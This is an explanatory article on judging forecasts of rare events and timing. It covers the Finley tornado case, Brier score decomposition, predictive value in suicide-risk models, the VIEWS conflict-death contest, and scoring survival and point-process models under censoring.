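When a record shows only whether someone acted, the limit on forecast accuracy can rise as the intervals get shorter. Suppose Ann writes at random, averaging 0.3 messages an hour, and the analyst records "message" or "no message" for each interval. With one-hour intervals, 74% are silent and the limit is 74%. With one-minute intervals the limit is 99.5%, although her timing is just as random. A forecaster can reach that limit by answering "no message" every minute.

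## Base rates and the appearance of skill

The best-known case of always answering "no" beating a serious forecaster comes from weather forecasting. From March to May 1884, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast tornadoes in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Usually twice a day, he stated whether conditions in each district favoured a tornado over the following hours. Murphy (1996) sets out the results in *The Finley Affair*.

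| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times (28 + 2,680), or 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert replied that someone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. Gilbert argued that Finley's measure gave as much credit for an easy "no" as for a difficult "yes".

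The case became the standard example because it started the study of how to check forecasts. Within six months Gilbert, the philosopher Charles Peirce and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle had each proposed better measures. According to Murphy, forecasters still use those measures, mostly under later names, and some people have unknowingly reinvented them.

The same 2,803 forecasts get very different scores depending on the measure. Gilbert subtracted the hits that Finley could expect by luck, about 1.8 (100 × 51 ÷ 2,803), and got a score of 0.22. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley caught (55%), subtracted the share of occasions without a tornado on which he raised a false alarm (2.6%), and got 0.52. Doolittle's measure gives 0.14. Always saying "no" scores zero on both Gilbert's and Peirce's measures.

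When events are rare, false alarms barely lower Peirce's score. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* notes that correct "no" forecasts then far outnumber all others, so the score comes close to the share of events caught. If Finley had raised twice as many false alarms, his score would have fallen only from 0.52 to 0.50.

### The Brier score and its parts

Finley answered only yes or no. For forecasts that give a probability, the usual measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

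BS = (1/N) × Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)².

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. If the true chance is q, a forecaster who states p can expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²,

which is smallest when p equals q.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, use a standard way to split the score, which dates from 1973:

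BS = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

To calculate the parts, an analyst groups the cases by the probability the forecaster stated. Finley's table has two groups, if we read his forecasts as 100% and 0%.

- *Uncertainty* is the base rate times one minus the base rate. For the tornadoes it is 0.0182 × 0.9818, or 0.0179. This is also the score of someone who states the base rate every time.
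- *Resolution* measures how far the event rates in the groups lie from the base rate. Tornadoes followed 28% of Finley's "yes" forecasts and 0.85% of his "no" forecasts. The resolution is 0.0025.
- *Reliability* measures how far the stated probabilities lie from those rates, so lower is better. Finley in effect stated 100% where the rate was 28%, and his reliability term is 0.0186.

Together they give a Brier score of 0.034. The *skill score* compares that with the score of a reference forecast:

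skill = 1 − BS ÷ BS of the reference.

Finley's skill relative to the base rate is −0.90, so his error was nearly twice that of someone who said "1.8%" every time. But his forecasts were informative, since a tornado was 33 times as likely after a "yes" as after a "no". If he had said 28% instead of "yes" and 0.85% instead of "no", the reliability term would have been zero and his Brier score 0.0153. His skill would then have been 14%, exactly Doolittle's figure. In the 1880s, Doolittle calculated the share of the base-rate forecast's error that Finley's information could have removed.

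A low base rate makes almost any Brier score look good. Suppose 2% of a company's subscribers cancel in a given month, and a forecaster who estimates each subscriber's chance of cancelling gets a Brier score of 0.018. Answering 50% for every subscriber would score 0.25, but simply answering 2% would score 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0196. The forecaster's score is only about 8% lower than that.

Suppose another forecaster predicts the replies to the mailing, where the base rate is 30%, and scores 0.15. That is about eight times as high as 0.018, but the base-rate forecast for the mailing scores 0.21, so this forecaster's error is 29% lower than the base-rate forecast's. This is why raw Brier scores can't be compared between question sets with different base rates. Anyone can also improve a raw score by adding questions whose answer is obviously "no". Li and colleagues therefore use the base rate as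 their reference when they test language models.

An 8% skill score can still be useful. For example, a forecaster would score 0.018 by giving 100 of every 1,000 subscribers a 14% chance of cancelling and the other 900 a 0.67% chance, if those probabilities are accurate. The first group would then include 14 of the 20 people who cancel, so a company that phoned only that group would reach 70% of the customers about to leave, along with 86 who were not.

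### When most alarms are false

Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen described this problem in psychology in 1955, in *Antecedent Probability and the Efficiency of Psychometric Signs, Patterns, or Cutting Scores*. They discussed a questionnaire meant to identify army recruits who would adjust badly to training. It flagged 55% of the recruits who did and 19% of those who didn't. If 5% of recruits adjust badly, only 13% of those it flags will do so. The army would then make the correct decision for about 80% of recruits by using the questionnaire, and for 95% by accepting everyone.

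A test's *sensitivity* is the share of events that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of non-events that it leaves unflagged. Suppose a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% is applied to 10,000 people, 2% of whom will take the action it predicts.

| | Will act | Will not act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
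| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who go on to act, here 160 ÷ 1,140, or 14%. It is low because people who won't act outnumber those who will by 49 to 1, so most flags are false even though the test wrongly flags only a tenth of the people who won't act.

In the United States, about 15 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, far below 2%. At that rate, the same test would be right about 0.12% of the people it flagged, or about one in 830. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 64 statistical models from 17 studies covering more than 14 million people. Most of the models separated the groups well overall, with accuracy of 0.80 or more, but for deaths by suicide most had a positive predictive value of 1% or less.

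Machine learning has not solved this problem. *Machine Learning Algorithms and Their Predictive Accuracy for Suicide and Self-Harm*, a 2025 review by Spittal, Guo and colleagues, covers 53 studies with more than 35 million medical records. About 6% of the people the algorithms classed as high risk later died by suicide, and fewer than 20% returned to health services after harming themselves. The algorithms missed more than half of the people who later did either, classing them as low risk. The 6% doesn't show that these algorithms are six times better than the earlier models, because predictive value rises with the base rate and the two reviews drew on different groups of patients.

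Published studies of such models often report the *AUC* first. This is the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen person who acted had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person who didn't, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC uses rates within each group, it doesn't depend on how many people are in each.

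| Base rate | AUC of the 80%/90% test | Flagged people who act |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.85 | 77% |
| 2% | 0.85 | 14% |
| 0.015% | 0.85 | 0.12% |

A *precision-recall curve* shows precision, which the AUC leaves out. It plots precision (another name for positive predictive value) against recall (another name for sensitivity) at every cut-off, and it leaves out correct "no" forecasts. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) used the area under this curve to tune the part of their system that predicts where armed conflict will kill people, because they considered correct zeros of little interest when violence is so rare.

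Random guessing gives an area under the precision-recall curve about equal to the base rate, so an area of 0.30 is very good if 2% of people act and no better than guessing if 30% do. Neither this area nor the AUC measures whether the stated probabilities are accurate. A forecaster who doubled every stated risk would keep the same ranking, and so the same AUC and precision-recall curve.

#### When a false alarm costs little

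A forecast can be worth acting on even when its predictive value is low. Suppose the company with the subscribers uses the 80%/90% test, a phone call costs £5, and a call to someone about to cancel saves £50 on average. Calling the 1,140 flagged people costs £5,700 and saves £8,000, while calling all 10,000 would cost £50,000 and save £10,000. A call is worth making when the person's probability of cancelling exceeds 10% (£5 ÷ £50), and for flagged people it is 14%.

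Peirce made this kind of calculation in his 1884 reply to Finley, and Murphy thinks he may have been the first to do it for weather forecasts. Always forecasting "no tornado" would have been more accurate than Finley's forecasts but could not have saved anyone. Finley gave 28 correct warnings and 72 false alarms, so his forecasts were worth having if a correct warning did more than about 2.6 times as much good as a false one did harm, which is plausible for people who could take shelter.

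Ross, Zuromski and colleagues also made the argument for suicide prevention in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients in the US* (2021), which calculated how accurate a model would have to be to justify its cost. At 95% specificity, a model needed a sensitivity of 17% if flagged patients received regular contact and follow-up, or about 36% if they received cognitive behavioural therapy. The researchers concluded that several existing models met these requirements.

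This depends on the action doing some good and little harm. A phone call probably meets that condition, but compulsory admission to hospital is much more doubtful when most alarms are false. The argument also supports giving extra help to people who are flagged, but not withholding it from everyone else, since more than half of the later cases in Spittal and colleagues' review came from the low-risk group. The 2022 self-harm guideline from NICE, the body that advises England's health service, tells clinicians not to use risk scales to predict suicide or to decide who should be offered treatment.

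### A ladder of reference forecasts

A high skill score is easier to get when the forecast used for comparison is weak. The base rate is a better comparison than a constant "no", but someone who knows a little about the people involved can easily beat it.

Suppose that half of the mailing's 1,000 recipients have written to the organisation before, and that 50% of these previous writers reply, compared with 10% of the other recipients. Suppose also that half of the previous writers answer 80% of the messages they get and half answer 20%. Among the other recipients, half answer 18% and half answer 2%.

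| Reference forecast | What the forecaster needs to know | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | Nothing | 0.300 |
| Base rate | The share of all recipients who reply | 0.210 |
| Group base rate | Whether the person has written before | 0.170 |
| The person's own past rate | How often the person has answered | 0.122 |

A new model that scores 0.120 has an error 60% lower than always saying "no", 43% lower than the base-rate forecast, 29% lower than the group rates, and less than 2% lower than the people's own past rates. A developer could truthfully report any of these figures, but only the last shows that the model has learned almost nothing beyond how often each person replies.

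The last row assumes a long record for each person. With a short one, the forecaster has to blend the person's record with the group's. If Ann has ignored both messages she has received, and 10% of her group reply, a forecast of 0% would be rash. The forecaster can add, say, five imaginary earlier messages, answered at the group's rate, which gives (0 + 5 × 0.10) ÷ (2 + 5), or about 7%. The right number to add depends on how much people in the group differ, which the forecaster can estimate from past data.

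The next baseline is a simple hazard model, which matters once some time has passed. Only about 7% of the people still silent on the fourth morning of the mailing will reply by the end of the week. A forecaster who still gives each of them the original 30% scores 0.119, worse than the 0.073 for always saying "no". A forecaster who uses the table of daily hazards gives them 7% and scores 0.068. That is a skill of 43% relative to the outdated 30% forecast, and all of it comes from counting the days. A language model that is told the date on which a message went out could show the same apparent skill without understanding anything about the recipients.

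The choice of baseline made a similar difference in Kooti and colleagues' e-mail study. The best method easily beat a constant guess, but it did only a little better than predicting that a person would take as long to reply as they did last time.

The reference also has to be one that someone could have used at the time. A base rate calculated from the test cases uses their outcomes, so it is slightly too hard to beat. One from an earlier period may be much too easy to beat if behaviour has changed since then. It is best to choose the references before the results come in, and to report several of them.

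### Forecasting deaths in war

These simple references can be hard to beat. VIEWS, an early-warning system run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, held a contest to forecast changes in the number of deaths from armed conflict. Most of the entries did worse than a forecast of no change.

*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes the second contest, which drew 24 entries from 13 teams. Teams predicted how many people would die each month in armed conflicts involving a state, for every country in the world, for squares about 55 kilometres across covering Africa and the Middle East, or for both. They forecast July 2024 to June 2025 from data ending in April 2024, and each year from 2018 to 2023 from data ending the previous October. There were no such deaths in 87% of country-months and 99% of square-months.

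Each forecast was a set of possible death counts, which together made up a probability distribution. Hegre and colleagues argue that a single expected death count isn't enough. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both give an expected count of 1.2, but an aid agency would prepare for them very differently.

The main score was the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to counts. It adds up the squared errors in the forecast chance of at least one death, at least two deaths, and so on, so lower is better. For a forecast that gives zero deaths a 100% chance, the CRPS equals the actual number of deaths. The organisers scored their own simple benchmarks on the six past years.

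| Benchmark | Average CRPS, countries | Average CRPS, squares |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 56.84 | 0.45 |
| Repeat the last known month | 158.16 | 2.15 |
| Draw from the past 20 years of records | 56.17 | 0.45 |
| The place's own last 12 months | 49.36 | 0.51 |
| The square and its neighbours, last 12 months | | 0.45 |

For countries, the best benchmark uses the country's own recent past and has 13% less error than always forecasting zero. Relying on the latest month alone is risky. A benchmark that repeated each country's October 2022 figure throughout 2023 had an error of 679, compared with 54 for always forecasting zero. For squares, repeating the last known month is also the worst choice, and no benchmark does noticeably better than always forecasting zero, because even 20 years of history is almost all zeros.

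In February 2025, while the contest was still running, PRIO reported that Conflictology, its own benchmark based on recent history, was leading the rankings for both countries and squares. The organisers had added it after the contest began, at the suggestion of the scoring committee, so it didn't count in the judging. One team, Drauz and Becker, had entered a forecast built on the same idea from the start.

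The contest ended in 2025, according to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026). Mittermaier and colleagues' system came first among the entries for squares. That ranking compares only the entries, so it doesn't show whether the system also overtook the benchmark that had been leading in February. Mittermaier and colleagues report a full comparison for the six earlier years. For each year, the table shows the CRPS of their main model, of always zero, and of the organisers' best benchmark that year.

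| Year | Always zero | Best benchmark | Mittermaier and colleagues | Error removed, against best benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.130 | 9.9% |
| 2019 | 0.115 | 0.107 | 0.101 | 5.4% |
| 2020 | 0.132 | 0.123 | 0.118 | 4.1% |
| 2021 | 0.940 | 0.928 | 0.925 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 1.138 | 1.131 | 1.127 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 0.224 | 0.223 | 0.215 | 3.9% |

The model's score was almost nine times worse in 2022 than in 2018, but so was everyone else's, because far more people died. Across the six years, the correlation between the model's score and the number of deaths was 0.99998, so the raw score almost entirely measures how violent the year was.

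The model's average lead over the best benchmark is about 0.007. To judge how much that matters, Mittermaier and colleagues simulated years with the same share of zeros and gradually spoiled a set of perfect forecasts by swapping some forecasts for violent squares with forecasts of zero for quiet ones. Spoiling a further 10% of the violent cases worsened the score by 0.018 to 0.027, so the lead is equivalent to getting roughly three or four more violent cases right in every hundred, a modest gain. The simulation can't show whether the lead was due to luck, but the model beat every benchmark in all six years, which is better evidence on that point.

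Yet the model came only fifth on average when ranked against five benchmarks country by country. Of the 80 countries, 32 had no deaths in any of the six years. The model always leaves a small chance of violence, so in those countries it loses narrowly to benchmarks that forecast zero deaths with certainty. It ranked first when the comparison included only countries and years with some violence.

This second ranking needs some care because it selects cases by their outcome. Dropping the peaceful countries would also improve the score of a forecaster who overstated the risk everywhere. The problem is limited here because the quiet squares and months within each violent country still count, and the model's lead in the yearly scores is based on all the countries.

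It is harder to know whether a lead of this size matters to the people who use such forecasts. PRIO says the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS forecasts, but that it rarely learns how because of political sensitivities. Nobody can work out how many false alarms are acceptable without knowing what a government does after an alarm.

### How few events limit a test

Hegre and colleagues asked for six extra years of forecasts because a single year contains too little violence to judge the forecasts by. In their country data, nine of the ten worst monthly scores for the always-zero forecast came from Ethiopia and Ukraine. A model's rank could therefore depend largely on how well it forecast two wars, even if the test contains many thousands of country-months.

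When the base rate is low, even a large test may include too few events to measure sensitivity precisely. In a test with 1,000 subscribers and a 2% base rate, about 20 will cancel. If a model catches 16 of them, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. Finley's 2,803 forecasts included only 51 tornadoes, and the interval for the 55% he caught is roughly 41% to 68%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because tornadoes often come in groups, as do months of war.

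Skill scores are just as uncertain. The forecaster from earlier gave a tenth of subscribers a 14% chance of cancelling and the rest 0.67%. If both figures are exactly right, the average gain over the base-rate forecast is 0.0016 per subscriber, with a standard deviation of about 0.027 across subscribers. Nearly all of the gain comes from the 14 subscribers who were given a 14% chance and did cancel.

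With 1,000 subscribers, the standard error of the average gain is 0.027 ÷ √1,000, or about 0.00085, so the expected gain is less than two standard errors. A test of that size would detect a statistically significant advantage only about half the time, even though the forecaster is better. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 2,200 subscribers, of whom about 44 would cancel. For the mailing, with its 30% base rate, the test would need only about 360 people if the forecaster had the same 8% skill and divided the recipients into two equal groups.

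If the difference between two models is half as large and the gains vary just as widely, detecting it takes four times as many cases. This makes it hard to choose between two good models of a rare event, and is one reason their ranking can change from one year to the next.

Very low probabilities are even harder to check. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 1,000 people a 0.1% chance of acting, and nobody acts. That outcome has a 37% chance if the forecast is right and a 5% chance if the true rate is 0.3%. In general, when none of n people act, the data are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 ÷ n, so to rule out a rate above 0.1%, we would need to see roughly 3,000 people all do nothing.

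## Scoring a forecast of when

The Brier score compares one probability with one yes-or-no outcome, but a forecast of when someone will act gives a probability for each day of the window and another for no action by the end. Researchers score such forecasts in several ways, which often rank forecasters differently.

### The error on the next date

The simplest measure compares the predicted wait with the actual one. The *root mean squared error* is

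RMSE = √[(1/n) × Σ(predicted wait − actual wait)²].

The *mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average size of the errors, without squaring. A forecaster gets the lowest RMSE by predicting the mean wait and the lowest MAE by predicting the median. In the bursty record with eight gaps of 5 minutes and two of 280, always predicting the mean, 60 minutes, gives a lower RMSE than always predicting the median, 5 minutes (110 against 123), but a higher MAE (88 against 55).

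Squaring the errors also lets a few long gaps dominate the score. Reply times in Kooti and colleagues' e-mail data vary so widely that forecasting the median (47 minutes) for every reply would give an RMSE only about 0.2% higher than forecasting the mean (19 hours).

Neither measure accounts for how sure the forecaster was. A forecaster who is certain of a reply on day 3 and one who thinks days 1 to 5 are equally likely can both name day 3, and they get the same error.

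Both measures also can be calculated only for people who replied, which leaves out the 700 who didn't answer the mailing. A forecaster who expects all 1,000 people to reply, after 2.2 days on average, therefore gets the same error as one who gives each person a 30% chance of replying and expects repliers to take 2.2 days. In *Position*, a critique of how researchers evaluate survival models, Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025) mention methods that fill in the missing waits with estimates. For the mailing, an analyst would have to estimate when 700 people will reply, even though a week of data can't show whether they ever will.

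### The concordance index

The most common measure in survival analysis is the *concordance index*, or C-index, which uses only the order in which people act:

C = pairs in the right order ÷ pairs that can be compared.

*Smooth Concordance Metrics for Survival Models* (2026) explains that the concordance index estimates the probability that the person who acts earlier has the higher predicted risk of acting. Two people can be compared if one acted while the other was still silent and under observation. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1.

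Suppose three recipients reply on days 1, 2 and 3, and a fourth stays silent all week. A forecaster who predicted replies after 10, 20, 30 and 40 days got every reply date wrong but has a concordance index of 1, because the order is right. Conversely, Lillelund and colleagues note that a model predicting roughly the average time for everyone can have a low mean absolute error (MAE) while ordering people almost at random.

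The index can also be a poor measure of timing, even when the order is what matters. The mailing has 240,921 comparable pairs. In 210,000 of them (87%), one person replied and the other didn't. In the remaining 30,921, both people replied, but on different days. A forecaster who knows who will reply but orders the repliers at random scores 0.94. One who orders the repliers perfectly but can't tell them from the people who don't reply scores 0.56.

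Censoring also affects the result, because ending observation early removes pairs. Suppose the organisation loses track of a fifth of the people still silent at the end of day 3, for reasons unrelated to whether they would reply. The chance that any two of those silent people are both still under observation is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, so the data contain too few comparisons that depend on later replies. A version of the index by Uno and colleagues corrects this by giving each remaining pair of this kind a weight of 1 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.6. The correction works if the losses are random or if recorded characteristics explain them. No common version works if people leave for unrecorded reasons that also affect when they act.

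Lillelund and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that more than 80% of survival studies used the C-index as their main measure. They also reviewed 92 papers from 2023 to 2025 and judged that about 72% used measures that did not fit the stated aim, often without stating or correcting for their assumptions about censoring. In one example, developers built a model to predict how long patients with leukaemia would survive but tested it only with the C-index. This measures whether the model ranked patients in the right order, but not whether those predicted to survive two years lived about that long.

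*The C-index illusion* (2026) extends the criticism beyond medicine by re-testing three published models from engineering, peer-to-peer lending and digital platforms. Its subtitle, "discrimination without calibration", refers to models that rank cases well but assign them the wrong probabilities.

The C-index is still a reasonable choice when people will use only the ranking. An organisation with time to phone 100 people needs to know whom to call first, and wrong dates do no harm as long as the ranking is right. The C-index is misleading when researchers use it to support a claim about dates or probabilities.

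### Scoring the whole distribution

Two measures use every probability in the forecast. The *log score* uses the likelihood from the earlier sections to judge a forecast instead of to fit a model. For each person, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, which is either a reply on a particular day or no reply within the week. The penalty is 0 if the forecaster gave that outcome a probability of 100%, and 4.61 if it gave 1%.

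The *CRPS*, which the VIEWS contest used for death counts, also works for waiting times. For the mailing it is

CRPS = Σ (F(d) − o(d))²,

where the sum covers days 1 to 7. F(d) is the forecast probability of a reply by the end of day d, and o(d) is 1 if the person has replied by then and 0 if not. F doesn't have to reach 1 by day 7, and whatever is left over is the probability of "not within the window".

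Suppose one recipient replies on day 4 and another stays silent all week. Two forecasters each give the same forecast for both people.

| Forecast | Day 3 | Day 4 | Another day | Not within the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates from the mailing | 3.5% | 2% | 24.5% | 70% |
| Day-3 forecast | 50% | 1% | 0% | 49% |

The next table shows their scores on three measures, where lower is better. For the date error, the predicted date is the average day of reply, assuming the person replies.

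| Measure | Forecast | Replier | Silent person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date error (days) | Base rates | 1.8 | no score | 1.8 |
| | Day-3 forecast | 1.0 | no score | **1.0** |
| Log penalty | Base rates | 3.91 | 0.36 | **4.27** |
| | Day-3 forecast | 4.61 | 0.71 | 5.32 |
| CRPS | Base rates | 2.18 | 0.45 | 2.63 |
| | Day-3 forecast | 1.21 | 1.29 | **2.50** |

The day-3 forecast wins on the date error, which leaves out the person who didn't reply. It loses on the log score because it gave only 1% to the day the reply came, and that score gives no credit for being a day early. The CRPS does give credit for a near miss, enough to put the day-3 forecast slightly ahead. The two forecasts tie on the C-index because neither forecaster distinguishes between the recipients.

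Two people are far too few to judge a forecaster. Over all 1,000 recipients, the base rates have an average CRPS of 1.29, compared with 1.63 for the day-3 forecast. Their average log penalty is 1.05, while the day-3 forecast's is infinite because it gave no chance to a reply on day 1, when 150 people replied. Both scores are proper, but a single outcome that a forecaster gave no chance can decide a comparison on the log score.

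The CRPS penalises a forecaster more for missing an early reply than a late one, because the error lasts for more days. A forecaster who is certain that someone will stay silent receives a penalty of 7 if that person replies on day 1, but only 1 if they reply on day 7. A forecaster can therefore predict last-minute replies poorly and receive only a small penalty, even though those replies matter a great deal if the organisation sets a deadline.

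### When the organisation loses track of people

These calculations assume that the organisation observes everyone for the full week, so each recipient has one of eight known outcomes (a reply on one of the seven days, or none). If it loses track of a fifth of the people still silent after day 3, as in the example above, it loses 151 people. On average, 44 of the remaining people reply on days 4 to 7 and 560 stay silent. Adding the 245 who replied earlier gives 849 people with a known outcome, of whom 289 (34%) replied. A forecast of the true rate, 30%, would then get a slightly worse Brier score than a forecast of 34%.

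The usual remedy is to weight the people who remain so that they also represent those who were lost. For the Brier score at day t, let S(t) be the forecast probability of silence and G(t) the probability of still being under observation. Each person then contributes:

- S(t)² ÷ G(tᵢ), if they replied at a time tᵢ up to day t;
- (1 − S(t))² ÷ G(t), if they are still silent and under observation at day t;
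- 0, if the organisation lost track of them before either could happen.

Here G is 1 for the first three days and 0.8 after that. The 44 late repliers count as 55 and the 560 silent people as 700, which recovers the size of the original mailing and its 30% reply rate. Averaging this score over all the days in a window gives the *integrated Brier score*, the weighted counterpart of the CRPS.

The weights are accurate only if the estimate of G is. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) points out that the weighted Brier score may stop being proper if the chance of losing track of someone depends on their characteristics and the weights don't allow for this. It attributes the problem to the difficulty of estimating the weights, not to the score itself. It also shows that a version of the CRPS for censored data, which another group had described as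 proper, is the integrated Brier score without weights and so is probably not proper. In the example, this unweighted score would reward the forecaster who says 34%.

If people leave for reasons that nobody recorded, weighting based on the recorded data can't fix the score. Lillelund and colleagues cite HACSurv, a model for data in which censoring and the event depend on each other. Its developers tested it partly with an integrated Brier score that assumes the two are independent, though they acknowledged that the score might be unreliable for such data.

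A score may not be proper even when people are lost from a study at random. In *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022) assume that these losses are unrelated to how long people would take to act. They prove that the weighted Brier score, its integrated version and the log-likelihood are then strictly proper if everyone eventually acts. All three can lose this property when a study ends before everyone has acted or when some people never will, as is normal when forecasting human action.

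Under the Brier score, people still silent at the end of the study make the best-scoring forecast understate the chance of silence. The effect grows at later dates and with heavier censoring. In the mailing, a careless program might count someone as silent on day 7 only if it has observed them beyond day 7. None of the 700 silent people would then qualify, and the best-scoring forecast would be that everyone replies.

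In simulations by Zobolas and colleagues, the log-likelihood still behaved like a proper score and separated good models from bad ones. The Brier score at a single late date did poorly, and the integrated Brier score fell in between. They recommend stopping the integrated score early, for example at the 80th percentile of follow-up times, and using a test set of at least 50 to 100 people. They consider earlier comparisons that used the integrated score largely trustworthy if they met these conditions.

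*Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) extends four standard scores to censored data and proves that the extended scores are proper under certain conditions that arise from dividing time into intervals. The extended log and Brier scores worked best on real datasets. The Python package probseer, which accompanies *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026), provides such scores.

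### Checking calibration over time

A forecast can score better than other forecasts and still give the wrong probabilities. The simplest check is to pick one date and compare the forecast with what had happened by then. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 70% chance of surviving the year and only 50 survive, it is badly calibrated at one year.

*D-calibration* checks all dates at once. If the forecasts are right, a tenth of people should act while their forecast probability of not having acted yet is between 100% and 90%, a tenth while it is between 90% and 80%, and so on. People who haven't acted when observation ends could act at any later point, so the analyst spreads each of them evenly over the range from their forecast probability at that time down to zero.

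The base rates pass this test in the mailing. Their forecast probability of silence falls from 100% to 70% over the week, and about 100 of the 300 people who reply do so during each ten-point fall. The 700 silent people are spread evenly over the remaining seven tenths, which also puts 100 in each. A forecaster who gave everyone a 60% chance of replying would fail, because the 700 would be spread over only four tenths, with 175 in each.

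But passing is easier than it looks, because the analyst fills seven of the ten levels by assumption. The check would be just as favourable to a forecast that everyone who hasn't yet replied will do so on day 8 as to a forecast that none of them ever will. The base rates also pass, although they give every recipient the same forecast. D-calibration is therefore useful alongside a proper score but can't replace one.

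### Neural models against simple ones

These choices matter for neural point processes because papers introducing new models have used different measures, datasets and baselines. In *On the Predictive Accuracy of Neural Temporal Point Process Models*, Bosser and Ben Taieb (2023) ran the largest comparison under a common setup up to that time, testing neural models alongside Hawkes and Poisson processes on 15 real-world datasets, including song plays, Wikipedia edits and restaurant reviews. They split the log-likelihood into one part for the timing of events and another for their type.

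A model that predicts the time to the next event directly, as a mixture of log-normal distributions, forecast timing best. On a scale where the median model scores 0 and lower is better, it averaged −1.44 on the datasets with several event types, against 1.21 for the Hawkes process and 1.86 for the Poisson process. Its timing forecasts were also well calibrated. The Hawkes process predicted event types best, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.45, against 0.42 for the best neural model. The neural models were overconfident about types.

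Two other findings make the neural models' lead less impressive. On most datasets, the models predicted about as well from the last few events as from the whole history. On seven of the 15 datasets, a simple model whose rate stays constant between events did about as well as the best, so these datasets can't show which model is better. One of the seven is Stack Overflow, a record of when users of a programming website earn badges, and researchers still use it.

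Bosser and Ben Taieb's likelihood includes the silence after the last event, which the EasyTPP benchmark leaves out. Several other choices still reduce the role of silence:

- They removed every record with fewer than two events, so anyone who did nothing is missing from the test.
- Their models assume that another event always comes eventually.
- Their calibration check uses only gaps that ended during the observation period. Gaps that outlasted it, which tend to be the long ones, do not count.

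Later benchmarks go beyond predicting the next event. Karpukhin, Shipilov and Savchenko (2024), in *HoTPP Benchmark*, test forecasts of many events within a given stretch of time. They found that modern neural models often did worse than simple statistical baselines, and that most of them produced forecasts with too little variety. Their new measure, T-mAP, adapts mean average precision, which summarises precision-recall curves. An event predicted during a silence can count as a false alarm, but a correct forecast of silence adds nothing to the score, as with any measure based on these curves.

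In *EVIL*, Berghaus tests the short evolved programs on five datasets: taxi trips, shopping on Taobao, Stack Overflow badges, Amazon reviews and retweets. The search took about 15 minutes and cost less than a dollar. The resulting program predicts the time until the next event by mixing the person's recent gaps between events with the average gap that follows the latest type of event. It predicts the next event's type by counting which types usually follow which.

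The main measure of timing is the *sMAPE*, the average of 200 × |predicted gap − actual gap| ÷ (predicted gap + actual gap). It runs from 0 to 200, and lower is better. The table gives the sMAPE for forecasts of the next five events. CDiff is a neural model trained separately on each dataset. FIM-PP is the network that Berghaus and colleagues trained on simulated records, and it was then trained further on each dataset. The last two columns give the scores of a program evolved on simulated records alone and one evolved on both simulated records and samples of the real data.

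| Dataset | Hawkes process | CDiff | FIM-PP | Program, simulated data | Program, with real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 86.4 | 89.5 | 71.1 | **69.7** | 71.0 |
| Taobao | 164.1 | 124.3 | 146.9 | **121.3** | 166.1 |
| Stack Overflow | **82.8** | 100.6 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 84.4 |
| Amazon | 173.7 | 81.3 | 78.7 | **57.9** | 71.2 |
| Retweets | **80.5** | 106.6 | 83.0 | 92.3 | 82.5 |

Either a short program or the Hawkes process has the lowest error on every dataset. The program evolved with real data beats CDiff on four of the five. It ran this test in 5 seconds on one processor core, while FIM-PP took 16 minutes on a specialised chip. Even the good results are rough, though. A forecaster would get an sMAPE of 71 by predicting every gap to be about twice as long as it turned out to be.

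Neural models do better when the measure also covers the types of events. The *optimal transport distance* measures how much moving, adding and deleting of events it takes to turn the predicted sequence into the real one. On this measure, the program evolved with real data is very slightly ahead on taxis and retweets, but on Amazon reviews its distance is 10.9, compared with 9.4 for the best neural model. Over 20 events, the program's error in the number of retweets of each type is 6.1, compared with 2.3 for CDiff.

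How FIM-PP compares with CDiff can depend on the choice of datasets. In Berghaus and colleagues' main comparison over 20 events, FIM-PP has a lower transport distance than CDiff on all four datasets. That comparison leaves out Taobao, where *EVIL* reports a distance of 60.1 for FIM-PP and 44.6 for CDiff. Berghaus and colleagues describe the results of Liu and Quan, who adapted a language model to event records, as a "modest success".

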